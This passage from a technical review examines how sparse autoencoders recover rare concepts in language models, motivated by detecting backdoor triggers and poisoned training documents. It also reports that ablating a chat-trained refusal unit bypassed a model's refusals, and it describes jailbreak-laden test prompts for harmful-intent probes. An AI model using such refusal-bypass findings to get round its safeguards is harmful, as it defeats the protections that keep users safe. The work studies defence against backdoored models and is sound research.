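| TopK, 30 active units | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| TopK, 50 active units | 94.5% | 23.4% |
| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, targets from 0.1% to 1% | 38.3% | 3.9% |

In the last row, the highest target is only a ninth of the concepts' frequency, and these limits on individual firing rates seem to have caused the poor result. A low overall L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had shown mixes concepts together, is unlikely to be the cause. With 8,192 units at these targets, about 33 could be active on an average input, which contains only 11.5 concepts. There was also no shortage of units, with 64 for every concept.

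One possible explanation is that units learned pairs of concepts. Any given pair appears together on about 1.2% of inputs, which is close to the highest target, so a unit for a pair fits the cap much better than a unit for a single concept. If two concepts have directions at right angles, the direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and would fail both tests.

This is evidence about common concepts, because all the misspecified targets were too low. For a rare concept, the problem is targets that are too high. The result supports the earlier suggestion that a single low target would harm the directions of common concepts most.

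The comparison with TopK, whose results Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, is also less favourable to GBA than it looks. All three TopK settings allow more active units than the average of 11.5 concepts per input, and recovery was best at the lowest setting. A setting near 12 might have done as well as GBA, although GBA has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know the right number in advance.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues did vary how common the concepts were. They split 384 concepts into a common half and a rare half, and trained dictionaries of 1,024 units with either a single target of 1% or four targets between 0.5% and 5%. With one target, recovery dropped sharply once the rare concepts were less than 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. With four, the dictionary still learned a good portion of the rare concepts when they were less than 0.1 times as frequent, although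 both versions had difficulty recovering them.

At a ratio of 0.1, the common concepts in this experiment have a frequency of about 1.4% and the rare ones about 0.14%. With $d=100$, the theorem's formula would allow targets of up to 3.8% for the rare concepts, so the single target of 1% should have worked. It did not work well, which suggests that the formula doesn't apply to data with unequal frequencies.

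A simple match between target and concept frequency does not explain the better result with four targets either, because even the lowest target was more than three times the rare concepts' frequency. Perhaps the groups with high targets learned the common concepts, which left the other units free to learn the rare ones. When Chen and colleagues made the concepts differ in strength instead of frequency, using several targets had no clear advantage over using one.

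Spreading the targets therefore reduces the harm that a single target does to rarer concepts. The experiment does not show whether several targets are better or worse than none, since both dictionaries had targets. The concepts it counted as rare occurred on about one input in 700.

### Tests on language models

Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 66,000 units on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using GitHub code and Wikipedia articles. At the same level of sparsity, GBA reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and better than the L1 penalty or a single target. Changing the lowest target made little difference as long as the highest was around 50%. That makes the method easy to tune, but it also shows that we can learn little about the rarest units from reconstruction error.

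They also checked whether dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn the same directions, as they should if the directions reflect something real in the model. Their plots cover only the top-ranked units (roughly the top 200 and the top 30), to keep rarely active units from influencing the result. In these plots, GBA was more consistent than TopK, and the L1 penalty was more consistent than both on most measures.

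In a separate comparison of all units, on average 0.37% of GBA units (about 240 of 66,000) had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in another run, compared with 0.32% (about 210) for TopK. Among the tenth of units with the highest maximum activations, the shares were about ten times as high, at 3.66% and 3.17%, so almost all the consistent units must be in that tenth. The other nine tenths, where units for rare concepts could well be, have hardly any consistent units to compare.

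The claim most relevant to rare concepts is that GBA captures "infrequent yet salient features" better than TopK. The evidence is a selectivity score, the number of standard deviations between a unit's highest activation and its mean. High-scoring GBA units mostly fired on between 0.1% and 10% of tokens. High-scoring TopK units fired more often, and TopK units that rarely fired had low scores.

A rate of 0.1% counts as "infrequent" here, but it is a thousand times the rate of a one-in-a-million concept, as a backdoor might be. The scores come from at most about 200,000 tokens of held-out text, in which such a concept has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing even once, so the test could hardly have detected a unit for it.

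Some of the apparent difference between the methods may also come from how Chen and colleagues count active units. They count a unit as active whenever its pre-activation is not negative, but TopK sets most of these values to zero, so the count overstates how often TopK units fire.

The individual examples of GBA units are convincing, but the concepts they represent are common. One unit fires just before the word "class" in code. Another fires when the model is about to output the name of an operating system, whether Ubuntu, Windows or macOS, so it represents a concept rather than a particular word.

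For a broader comparison, they trained GBA on Gemma 2 2B and evaluated it with *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs. Against six other methods with a similar L0, GBA came first on four of nine measures. It explained 90.2% of the variance in the activations, compared with 87.1% for the next best. Its absorption score, which measures how often a specific unit keeps a more general one from firing, was 0.004, compared with 0.016. GBA did less well on tests of whether changing a few units affects only the intended concept.

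GBA also had the largest share of live units, at 97%. As with Ayonrinde's Feature Choice, the training rule almost ensures this result.

To check that the low absorption score was genuine, Chen and colleagues tested how well units identify the first letter of a token, which measures detection as well as direction. The average F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7, and they report scores below 0.5 for ordinary SAEs. But first letters are among the most common concepts, and none of their experiments tested a trigger, deception or any other safety-relevant concept.

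### How low the targets can go

Chen and colleagues recommend a lowest target between 0.1% and 0.01%. Below that range, many units die. When they pushed the targets lower, moved more units into the low groups or made the upward steps smaller, more than half of the dictionary's units could die.

Even Chen and colleagues' sparsest run on Gemma, which kept the lowest target at 0.01%, had 28% dead units. It also did worse than all six other methods at removing a misleading cue from a classifier, scoring 0.107 while the others scored at least 0.209. Chen and colleagues suspect that too many units were in groups with very low targets and that the dictionary had failed to learn the cues. Low targets can therefore make a dictionary miss some ordinary concepts without any sign that it has learned rare ones.

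The buffer size helps explain why low targets are unstable. With a target of one firing per 100,000 tokens, a unit should fire 0.4 times per buffer of 40,000 tokens, but it can only fire a whole number of times. If it doesn't fire, its bias goes up. If it fires once, its measured rate is 2.5 times the target and its bias goes down, so the bias never settles. If the upward and downward steps were equal, the unit would fire about once per 58,000 tokens, and any lower target would give the same result. If the upward steps are a hundred times smaller than the downward ones, the unit won't fire in most buffers.

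With a longer buffer, the algorithm could measure lower rates without extra memory, since it only has to store a count and a maximum for each unit. A buffer of 10 million tokens would contain a one-in-a-million concept about ten times, enough to tell its unit apart from a dead one. But the 800 million tokens of training on Qwen would then allow only 80 adjustments, and a unit that starts by firing on half of all tokens needs more than 200 to become that selective. The steps would have to be larger or the training much longer. The 100 million distinct tokens in that training run would also contain only about 100 examples of the concept, whatever the targets are.

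## Why rare concepts are hard to learn even without a rate target

Even without a firing-rate target, units for rare concepts improve more slowly during training than units for common ones, and a dictionary of limited size has no units left for the rarest concepts. A target does harm only where it adds to these losses, so judging its harm requires knowing how large they are without it.

### Rare concepts produce weak gradients

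Take one unit and one concept, and suppose that nothing else interferes. The unit outputs 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The concept's true direction is $d$, and the unit's current direction is $\phi$. On a token with the concept, the loss $\tfrac12\|d-\phi\|^2$ has the gradient $\phi-d$. On every other token the unit is off, and the gradient is zero. The average over all tokens is therefore

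$$\nabla L = f\,(\phi-d).$$

For a concept that occurs on a fraction $f$ of tokens, a training step of size $\eta$ removes a fraction $\eta f$ of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the error takes about $2.3/(\eta f)$ steps. With $\eta=0.1$, that is 2,300 steps for a concept that occurs on 1% of tokens and 23 million steps for one that occurs on one token in a million.

If the unit fires on only a tenth of the concept's occurrences, it learns from them at a tenth of this speed. A firing-rate floor could help by making a unit that almost never fires respond to more of the occurrences, but it cannot add occurrences to the data.

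Vafaii, Rao and colleagues extend this calculation to a whole dictionary in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. If $\Phi$ holds the directions of all $K$ units and $\Phi^*$ holds the best directions for the current batch, ordinary gradient descent follows

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -\eta\,(\Phi-\Phi^*)\,E.$$

Each off-diagonal entry of the matrix $E$ is the share of tokens on which a pair of units is on together, and each diagonal entry is a unit's firing rate $\rho_i$. Their theorem states that error in the slowest direction takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long to shrink by a given fraction as error in the fastest. The true ratio can be larger, because when units often fire together, the data contain little information about how much each one contributes.

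If rates fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ from the most common unit to the $K$-th, the ratio is at least $K^{\alpha}$. For $K=16{,}384$, this lower bound is 128 if $\alpha=0.5$ and about 16,384 if $\alpha\approx1$, which is Ayonrinde's estimate for GPT-2.

Most SAEs are less sensitive to frequency than this because they train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients. A rare unit's gradient is zero on most tokens, so its mean is proportional to $f$ and its root mean square to $\sqrt f$. Dividing the first by the second gives a learning speed proportional to $\sqrt f$. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with the divisor frozen at its expected value near the optimum, the condition number (here the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds) is at least $K^{\alpha/2}$, which is about 11 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 128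 for $\alpha=1$. In the one-unit example, going from 1% of tokens to one in a million slows learning by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

Both results assume that the units already fire on the right tokens. They describe how fast a unit refines its direction, but not how it comes to represent a rare concept when common concepts compete for the same unit.

### Dividing out the frequency

Vafaii and colleagues propose a method called BeFOND that removes the frequency factor. It uses natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the model's predictions instead of how much it changes the weights. Changing the direction of a unit that is almost never on hardly affects the predictions, so the method takes a larger step. For the isolated unit, the update becomes

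$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{f}{\pi}\,(d-\phi),$$

where $\pi$ is how often the model expects the unit to be on. If $\pi=f$, every unit learns at the same speed, whatever its frequency.

This correction only works if each unit has its own $\pi$. If every unit used 0.001, the division would speed them all up equally, and the one-in-a-million concept would still be learned 10,000 times more slowly than the concept on 1% of tokens. During training, BeFOND mostly takes the expected rates from its latest estimates for the current batch, which keeps them close to the units' actual activity. The units learn at exactly the same speed only when the expected pairwise rates also match the actual ones.

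Learning a rare concept as fast as a common one does not provide more examples of it. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens processed by Gemma 2 2B. In that many tokens, a one-in-a-million concept appears about 50 times, and a one-in-a-billion trigger has only a 5% chance of appearing.

### Prior rates that follow the data

BeFOND has no encoder. For each token it starts with a prior probability $\pi_i$ that unit $i$ is on, then revises this into an estimate $r_i$ over several steps. The quantity it minimises consists of the expected reconstruction error and

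$$\beta\sum_i\left[r_i\ln\frac{r_i}{\pi_i}+(1-r_i)\ln\frac{1-r_i}{1-\pi_i}\right].$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the classic two-sided penalty, but the classic penalty compares a unit's average activation over the data with a rate that somebody chose. BeFOND compares the estimate for a single token with a rate that training learns:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\eta_0\,\beta\,(\bar r_i-\pi_i),$$

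where $\bar r_i$ is the average estimate over a batch. The prior stops moving when it equals that average. A unit that is on for one token in 50,000 therefore ends up with a prior of about one in 50,000.

The penalty pulls each estimate back towards the prior, which Vafaii and colleagues call a "homeostatic leak". The strength of this leak is $-\beta(u_i-u_{0,i})$, where $u_i=\ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$ is the log-odds of the estimate and $u_{0,i}$ is the log-odds of the prior. The leak acts while BeFOND processes a single token. Unlike Group Bias Adaptation and SAILnet, it does not push a unit to fire after a long silence.

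Across tokens, BeFOND's feedback runs in the opposite direction from SAILnet's. A SAILnet neuron that fires often gets a higher threshold, whereas a BeFOND unit that is often on gets a higher prior and needs less evidence next time. At the start of the revision, a unit needs evidence above $\beta\ln\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$ to be more likely on than off. With $\beta=1$, that is 2.2 for a unit with a prior of 10% and 9.2 for one with a prior of one in 10,000. The stricter requirement protects a rare unit's precision. The unit can still turn on, because each revised estimate replaces the prior as the point to which the leak returns, and steady evidence can overcome a low starting value.

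The main synthetic tests set a floor of one in 100,000 on each prior and a cap of three in 10,000 on their average, but neither is a firing-rate target. The cap would allow only about five of 16,384 units to be on at the start of the revision, yet about 36 were on at the end. For a one-in-a-million concept, the floor would set the prior ten times too high, which lowers the evidence needed for the unit to fire from 13.8 to 11.5 at $\beta=1$. This would make some false firings easier, but it would not require the unit to fire.

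### Tests on concepts with known frequencies

Researchers have no list of a language model's true concepts, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known concept directions in 768 dimensions. The concepts' frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, rescaled to run from 40% down to 0.05%. Many concepts belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept can occur only together with a more general one. An average sample contains about 34 concepts. The directions overlap about as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect if Gemma 2 2B represented a billion concepts.

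Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing dictionaries with only 4,096 units, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer units than the model has concepts. The best of these dictionaries reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contain information that the dictionaries fail to isolate even for common concepts. Some units in dictionaries with a low L0 fired far too rarely to count as alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. This is another reason not to assume that a rarely active unit represents a rare concept.

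Vafaii and colleagues used the same benchmark with 16,384 units, one for every concept, so a shortage of units could not explain a miss. They matched units to concepts one to one and calculated F1 for all concepts and for the rarest quarter ("Rare F1"):

| Method | Dead units | F1, all concepts | Rare F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.326 | 0.187 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
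| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| L1 penalty | 149 | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| JumpReLU, with revival | 367 | 0.849 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK, with revival | 504 | 0.683 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka, with revival | 495 | 0.835 | 0.846 |

The first six rows are averages over three runs, and the last three come from single runs. Matryoshka dictionaries also require smaller subsets of their units to reconstruct the input without the other units. Matching pursuit chooses units one at a time, as Perrinet's image model does.

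Ordinary training missed many rare concepts even though no unit had a firing-rate target and the rarest concept appeared about 100,000 times in 200 million training samples. Rare F1 was below 0.53 for the four most common kinds of SAE, and all four scored 0.12 to 0.15 lower on the rarest quarter of concepts than on concepts in general.

This gap disappears in the Matryoshka dictionary with revival, and matching pursuit does slightly better on rare concepts than on the rest, so slow gradients alone cannot explain the poor results of the ordinary dictionaries. Dead units probably account for much of the difference, since nearly half of the JumpReLU units were dead before the change. But reviving units is not enough, because the L1 dictionary had few dead units and still detected rare concepts poorly.

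Vafaii and colleagues also divided the concepts into fifths by frequency. In every fifth, BeFOND had the highest F1 and the highest share of concepts whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a unit's direction. The gains from revival extended to the rarest concepts.

MinFire, one of the revival methods, gives some direct evidence about firing-rate floors. In the BatchTopK run, it kept each unit's strongest positive activation in every batch of 1,024 samples before other activations competed for the remaining places. For the first 90% of training, this acted as a floor of roughly one firing per thousand samples, about twice the frequency of the rarest concepts (one in 2,000). The floor could take up as many as 16 of the 45 active units per sample. Even so, Rare F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.59.

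MinFire may not be the only cause of this result, because the run also had a higher L0 and a learning rate that fell towards the end. The result still shows that a dictionary can learn a concept even when the floor is somewhat above the concept's frequency. The units' directions were almost as accurate as those in the revived Matryoshka dictionary (average cosine similarity of 0.81 versus 0.84), but Rare F1 was much lower. Units that fire too often would produce this pattern, and the excess could come from the floor or from the L0, which was 45 when the true value is about 34.

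### How much of BeFOND's advantage comes from the frequency correction

Unlike the units of ordinary SAEs, BeFOND's units also compete to be on during the revision steps, so one explanation for an activation weakens the others. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. With no evidence from the roof either way, each has a probability of 29%. If the roof is wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, although the lawn is no wetter. A common concept can similarly account for an activation that would otherwise turn on a rare unit with an overlapping direction.

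A separate test of the learning rule compared versions of BeFOND that used natural gradients with versions that used ordinary gradient steps. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, Rare F1 reached 0.28 after 1,000 updates, or about 2 million samples. Two versions that used ordinary steps for learning remained below 0.28 after 100,000 updates. This supports the theory, but each version had its own tuned settings. Also, a related method that learned its directions with Adam reached a Rare F1 of 0.73 in the main comparison.

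The benchmark also suits BeFOND, whose units are either on or off, because most concepts in the data have a fairly constant strength when present. Vafaii and colleagues switched off an option that makes a specific concept's strength depend on the strength of the more general concept it falls under. Activations in language models may vary more.

BeFOND's improvement was much smaller on Gemma 2 2B. With dictionaries of 524,288 units, it averaged 78.9% accuracy across 113 classification tasks when using the best single unit for each task, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same data. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. Its benefit for very rare concepts remains untested, because the Gemma tasks do not separate rare concepts from common ones and even the rarest synthetic concept is 500 times as common as a one-in-a-million concept.

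### How many units it takes to cover a rare concept

Templeton and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size by looking for units that represented specific named things. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five units that responded most strongly to the phrase's last token. The model then labelled each unit, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman was too broad, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" was barely specific enough.

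Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million units, had units for only about 60% of London's boroughs. The language model could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so it had learned far more than the dictionary's individual units covered.

Templeton and colleagues then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 names in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own unit when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live units. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live units, so this frequency fell from about one in a million in the smallest to about one in 12 million in the largest. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live units, the curves of coverage against frequency nearly coincided for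 the three dictionaries.

Zipf's law may explain this, as Templeton and colleagues speculate. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs on a share $c/i$ of tokens. If a dictionary gives its $N$ live units to the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covers has frequency $c/N$, which is slightly below $1/N$ if $c$ is slightly below 1. This is much better coverage than the theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg can guarantee. With ten times as many concepts as units, the concepts left over would together be more frequent than the most common one, and the theorem would guarantee hardly anything.

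If the relationship continues to hold, learning a one-in-a-billion trigger would take a dictionary with about a billion live units. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of units. At 1,000 examples per concept, learning the trigger would take a trillion tokens. Reviving every dead unit in the largest dictionary would bring it to 34 million live units, but the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of being learned would fall only from one in 12 million to one in 34 million.

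These frequencies are approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted a name only when it had a space on both sides, in data that resembled the SAE's training data. Their count includes irrelevant uses of words such as "lead", misses names followed by a comma, and leaves out passages that describe a thing without naming it, although units often respond to those too. The SAE's data was also very similar to the language model's training data, so the study does not show whether a concept lacks a unit because the SAE rarely saw it or because the language model learned it poorly. A backdoor trigger could be different, since training has given the language model a strong response to it.

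A dictionary can also represent a concept without giving it a unit of its own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, one unit for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The study also considered only five units per phrase and relied on automatic labels, so it may have counted some units as missing that were present but weaker or badly labelled.

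### What larger dictionaries do with extra units

Some of the extra units in a larger dictionary make finer divisions of concepts that a smaller one already covers, rather than representing rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco unit in their dictionary of 1 million units, two in the one of 4 million, and eleven in the one of 34 million. Other extra units represented new concepts, such as the earthquake units in the two larger dictionaries, which had no counterpart in the smallest.

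Michaud, Gorton and McGrath explain why an SAE might divide a feature more finely in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). Some features may occupy more than one dimension. The time of year, for example, could lie on a circle instead of along a single direction. When they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, adding units so that each covered a smaller arc slightly reduced the loss.

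Slightly reducing the error on a common feature can lower the average squared error more than learning a rare concept. Suppose both have a strength of 1. A unit that perfectly reconstructs a concept found on one in a million tokens lowers the average by 0.000001. An extra unit for a feature found on 1% of tokens lowers it by 0.00001, ten times as much, by removing only a thousandth of the error that leaving out the feature would cause. Adding units might therefore extend coverage more slowly than the results for elements and cities suggest.

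More recent tests also show that larger dictionaries do not always improve single-unit detection. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compares units with labelled concepts in photographs. For one set of image embeddings, BatchTopK dictionaries matched the concepts best at 512 units and did worse at larger sizes, while TopK dictionaries generally improved up to 2,048 units. The paper subtracts the score of an untrained SAE because larger dictionaries have more chances of an accidental match. In the Gemma experiments of Vafaii and colleagues, BatchTopK and Matryoshka gained only about 0.6 percentage points in single-unit accuracy from a 32-fold increase in dictionary size. But all of those dictionaries were trained on the same 50 million tokens, so the larger ones may have had too little data.

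### Where a target could add to the losses

The completeness study lets us estimate which concepts a uniform target would put at risk. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 of about 12 million live units fired on an average token, so the mean firing rate was below about one token in 40,000. A concept had an even chance of being covered if its frequency was about one in 12 million. Without a rate target, the dictionary therefore had a reasonable chance of covering concepts that occurred up to 300 times less often than its average unit fired.

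If every live unit had to fire at a mean rate of one in 40,000, a unit for a concept just common enough to have an even chance of being covered could have at most 1 in 300 of its firings on that concept, counting any activation above zero as a firing. For a one-in-a-million concept, which the dictionary would probably cover without a rate target, the limit would be 1 in 25. The actual limits are probably somewhat looser, because units also fire on descriptions of a concept that the word counts leave out. A one-in-a-billion trigger would almost certainly lack a dedicated unit in a dictionary of this size, with or without the target.

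## Training dictionaries on data where the rare concept is common

Researchers can raise a concept's frequency $f$ by changing the SAE's training data. If they include text containing the concept $c$ times as often as usual, its frequency rises to about $cf$, as long as the extra text remains a small part of the total. Ordinary gradient descent then learns the concept about $c$ times as fast, and Adam about $\sqrt c$ times as fast. (BeFOND also speeds up learning, but by changing the training method.) If the firing-rate target $p$ stays fixed, the highest precision a feature can reach on the training data rises from $f/p$ to $cf/p$.

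### How much oversampling a fixed target needs

In the lowest group of Group Bias Adaptation, a unit for a one-in-a-million concept would fire about once per 17,000 tokens, or about 60 times as often as the concept occurs. Oversampling the concept by a factor of 60 removes this mismatch and, in a training set of 100 million tokens, raises the number of examples from 100 to 6,000. The target applies only during training, so on ordinary text the unit can then fire once per million tokens, matching the concept's frequency.

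Going halfway helps much less. Suppose the unit catches every occurrence, and its surplus firings are as common in ordinary text as in the training data. Its precision on ordinary text is then

$$\frac{f}{f+(p-cf)}.$$

With $c=30$, half of the unit's firings in training are on the concept, but its precision on ordinary text is only 3.2%, up from 1.7% without oversampling. Most of the benefit comes when $cf$ gets close to $p$.

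Oversampling a concept also oversamples the rest of each document that contains it. If the concept occurs once per 1,000-token document, raising its frequency to one in 17,000 tokens requires about 6% of the training data to be such documents, however rare the concept was originally. For a training set of 100 million tokens, that is about 6,000 documents. An auditor who had only the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues would have to repeat each one 24 times.

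The experiments below used SAEs without a two-sided firing-rate target for each unit. They test whether enriched data produce better units, but the benefit under a fixed target has only been calculated.

### Units that appear when the data change

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an early trial on Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the 34-million-unit dictionary had few units specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones covered resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data. Afterwards, the most important unit for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another responded to the dispersal of viral particles. The researchers present this result as preliminary and don't report how much text they added or how precise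 the new units were.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison. They trained two SAEs with identical settings on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using 400 million tokens each, of general text for one and chatbot conversations for the other. As a reference, they used the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

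A single unit from the chat dictionary approximated this direction better than 32 units from the general dictionary combined. Removing that unit's direction from the model's activations bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction. The closest unit in the general dictionary seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb", rather than to harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions were too rare in the general text for training to assign them one of the dictionary's 32,768 units. They trained only one SAE per dataset, but the result fits what Templeton and colleagues found about frequency and coverage.

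*Resurrecting the Salmon* restricts the training data to a whole field, medicine. Its dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope dictionaries at the same L0. Their units included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations, whereas the Gemma Scope examples include units for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

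The comparison favours the medical dictionaries, because general dictionaries also have to represent everything outside medicine. It also doesn't measure how recovery varies with a concept's frequency. A disease mentioned once per million tokens of this dataset would still have only about 50 examples.

Small datasets can also make individual units less reliable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of web text with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference early on. But in one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of units closely matched a unit in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Some of the mismatch would probably remain even with equal data, since SAEs that start from different random weights also learn different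 units.

### Finding the right text from a few examples

Rare concepts often have no ready-made dataset. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample and search a large corpus for similar text. They then continue training an existing general SAE on that text, and call the result a Specialized SAE.

For physics, they started with a sample of 9,200 tokens and used it to collect 13.9 million tokens from a web corpus. They tried a keyword search and a search that turns each text into a vector and picks the texts whose vectors are most similar to the sample's. They also tried re-ranking the results by whether training on a text would change the SAE in the same direction as training on the sample. The vector search worked better than the keyword search, and re-ranking helped a little more. SAEs fine-tuned on text from any of these methods reconstructed physics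 text better than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole web corpus.

Training repeatedly on the sample itself improved results on similar text but made them worse on physics text in another format. Repeating 250 documents 24 times may therefore teach the unit the template along with the concept.

To measure coverage of rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each unit's direction most strongly promotes in the language model's output. They sorted the tokens in physics papers by frequency and calculated what share appeared on at least one list. The Specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than the SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus. However, tokens correspond only roughly to concepts, and the test doesn't measure whether a unit fires when the token appears in the input.

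### Giving more weight to badly rebuilt examples

Even within physics text, common concepts dominate an average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted risk minimisation, which replaces the average over a batch of $N$ examples with

$$\tilde L = \frac1t \ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In the gradient, example $i$ has the weight

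$$\frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}.$$

Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, one with a loss of 3 and the rest with a loss of 1. The badly rebuilt token gets 0.02% of the weight under the ordinary average, but 84% with $t=5$. Muhamed and colleagues set $t$ to 500 and a billion, at which the worst example usually gets nearly all the weight.

A concept that occurs once per million tokens appears in about one such batch in 244. If the token with the concept is always the one the SAE reconstructs worst in that batch, the concept's share of the total weight rises about 4,000-fold, and nobody needs to know what the concept is. But the weight goes to whatever the SAE reconstructs worst, which may be noise or an unusual token with no safety relevance.

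In a small test on children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it increased coverage of rare tokens further, and a language model could predict more accurately from a unit's label whether the unit would fire, but the units also fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading finer control for better recall, so a tilted dictionary may be good at detecting unusual content but less good at identifying it.

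### Accuracy on biographies

The main practical test of Specialized SAEs used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They then switched off the SAE units most responsible for the classifier's use of gender and tested it on men and women in both professions. The specialised dictionaries had received extra training on 8 million tokens, found by a search that started from five biographies.

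The table shows accuracy for whichever of the four groups the classifier handled worst. It was 24.4% before any units were switched off.

| Dictionary | After switching off units | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its units | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut, then specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The 12.5-percentage-point gain in the first column is large, but it nearly disappears when the classifier is retrained. The last two rows are more relevant to missing concepts, because cutting the dictionary removed useful units and specialised training recovered most of what was lost. The general dictionaries apparently received no extra training on random text, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Gender is also a common concept, and the number of units to switch off was chosen using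 labelled examples.

### What a specialised dictionary forgets

A dictionary with a fixed number of units has to represent other text less well to learn a new field. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, using Qwen 2.5 7B and speeches from United Nations debates. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the speeches raised its explained variance on them from about 69% to 85%, but lowered it on general text from 72% to 52%.

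They avoided most of this by leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a second, small one on its reconstruction errors. With 1,024 extra units, about five of which fired per token, explained variance rose to 77% on the speeches and stayed at 72% on general text. An auditor could add a small dictionary like this for each suspected danger without losing the units that already work.

Heavily enriched data can also make units look more precise than they will be in use. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) trained an SAE on 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful, and looked for refusal units on prompts with the same balance. A unit that fires on every harmful prompt and on 1% of harmless ones would have 99% precision on such data. If only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, the unit's precision would fall to 1%.

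### When a simple probe does better

Collecting examples of a concept requires knowing what to collect. Someone with labelled examples can also train a linear probe, which classifies activation vectors using a weighted sum of their coordinates and needs no dictionary.

Smith and colleagues compared the two on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (additions meant to get around the model's refusals), and tested on different prompts with new jailbreaks. The linear probe's area under the curve, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.999.

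The best single units in the original Gemma Scope dictionaries did much worse than the probe. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on real chat conversations closed about half the gap, and training new ones entirely on chat data worked about as well. Combinations of around 20 units could fit the training prompts but were less reliable than the probe on the new jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues also added the probe's few thousand training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times, but this made no significant difference. In some runs they also reset a share of the units, in case all of them were already in use for other concepts, and that did not help noticeably either. The results were noisy, but they suggest that more examples are not always enough. Moving from web text to conversations did help, as it did for Kissane and colleagues.

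One possible reason, suggested by Smith and colleagues, is that "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts in the model rather than a single one, or a fuzzy category that depends on who labels the prompts. A probe can match such a category by combining hundreds of directions, which a single unit can't do. The dictionaries also lost some relevant information, since probes trained on their reconstructions did slightly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations.

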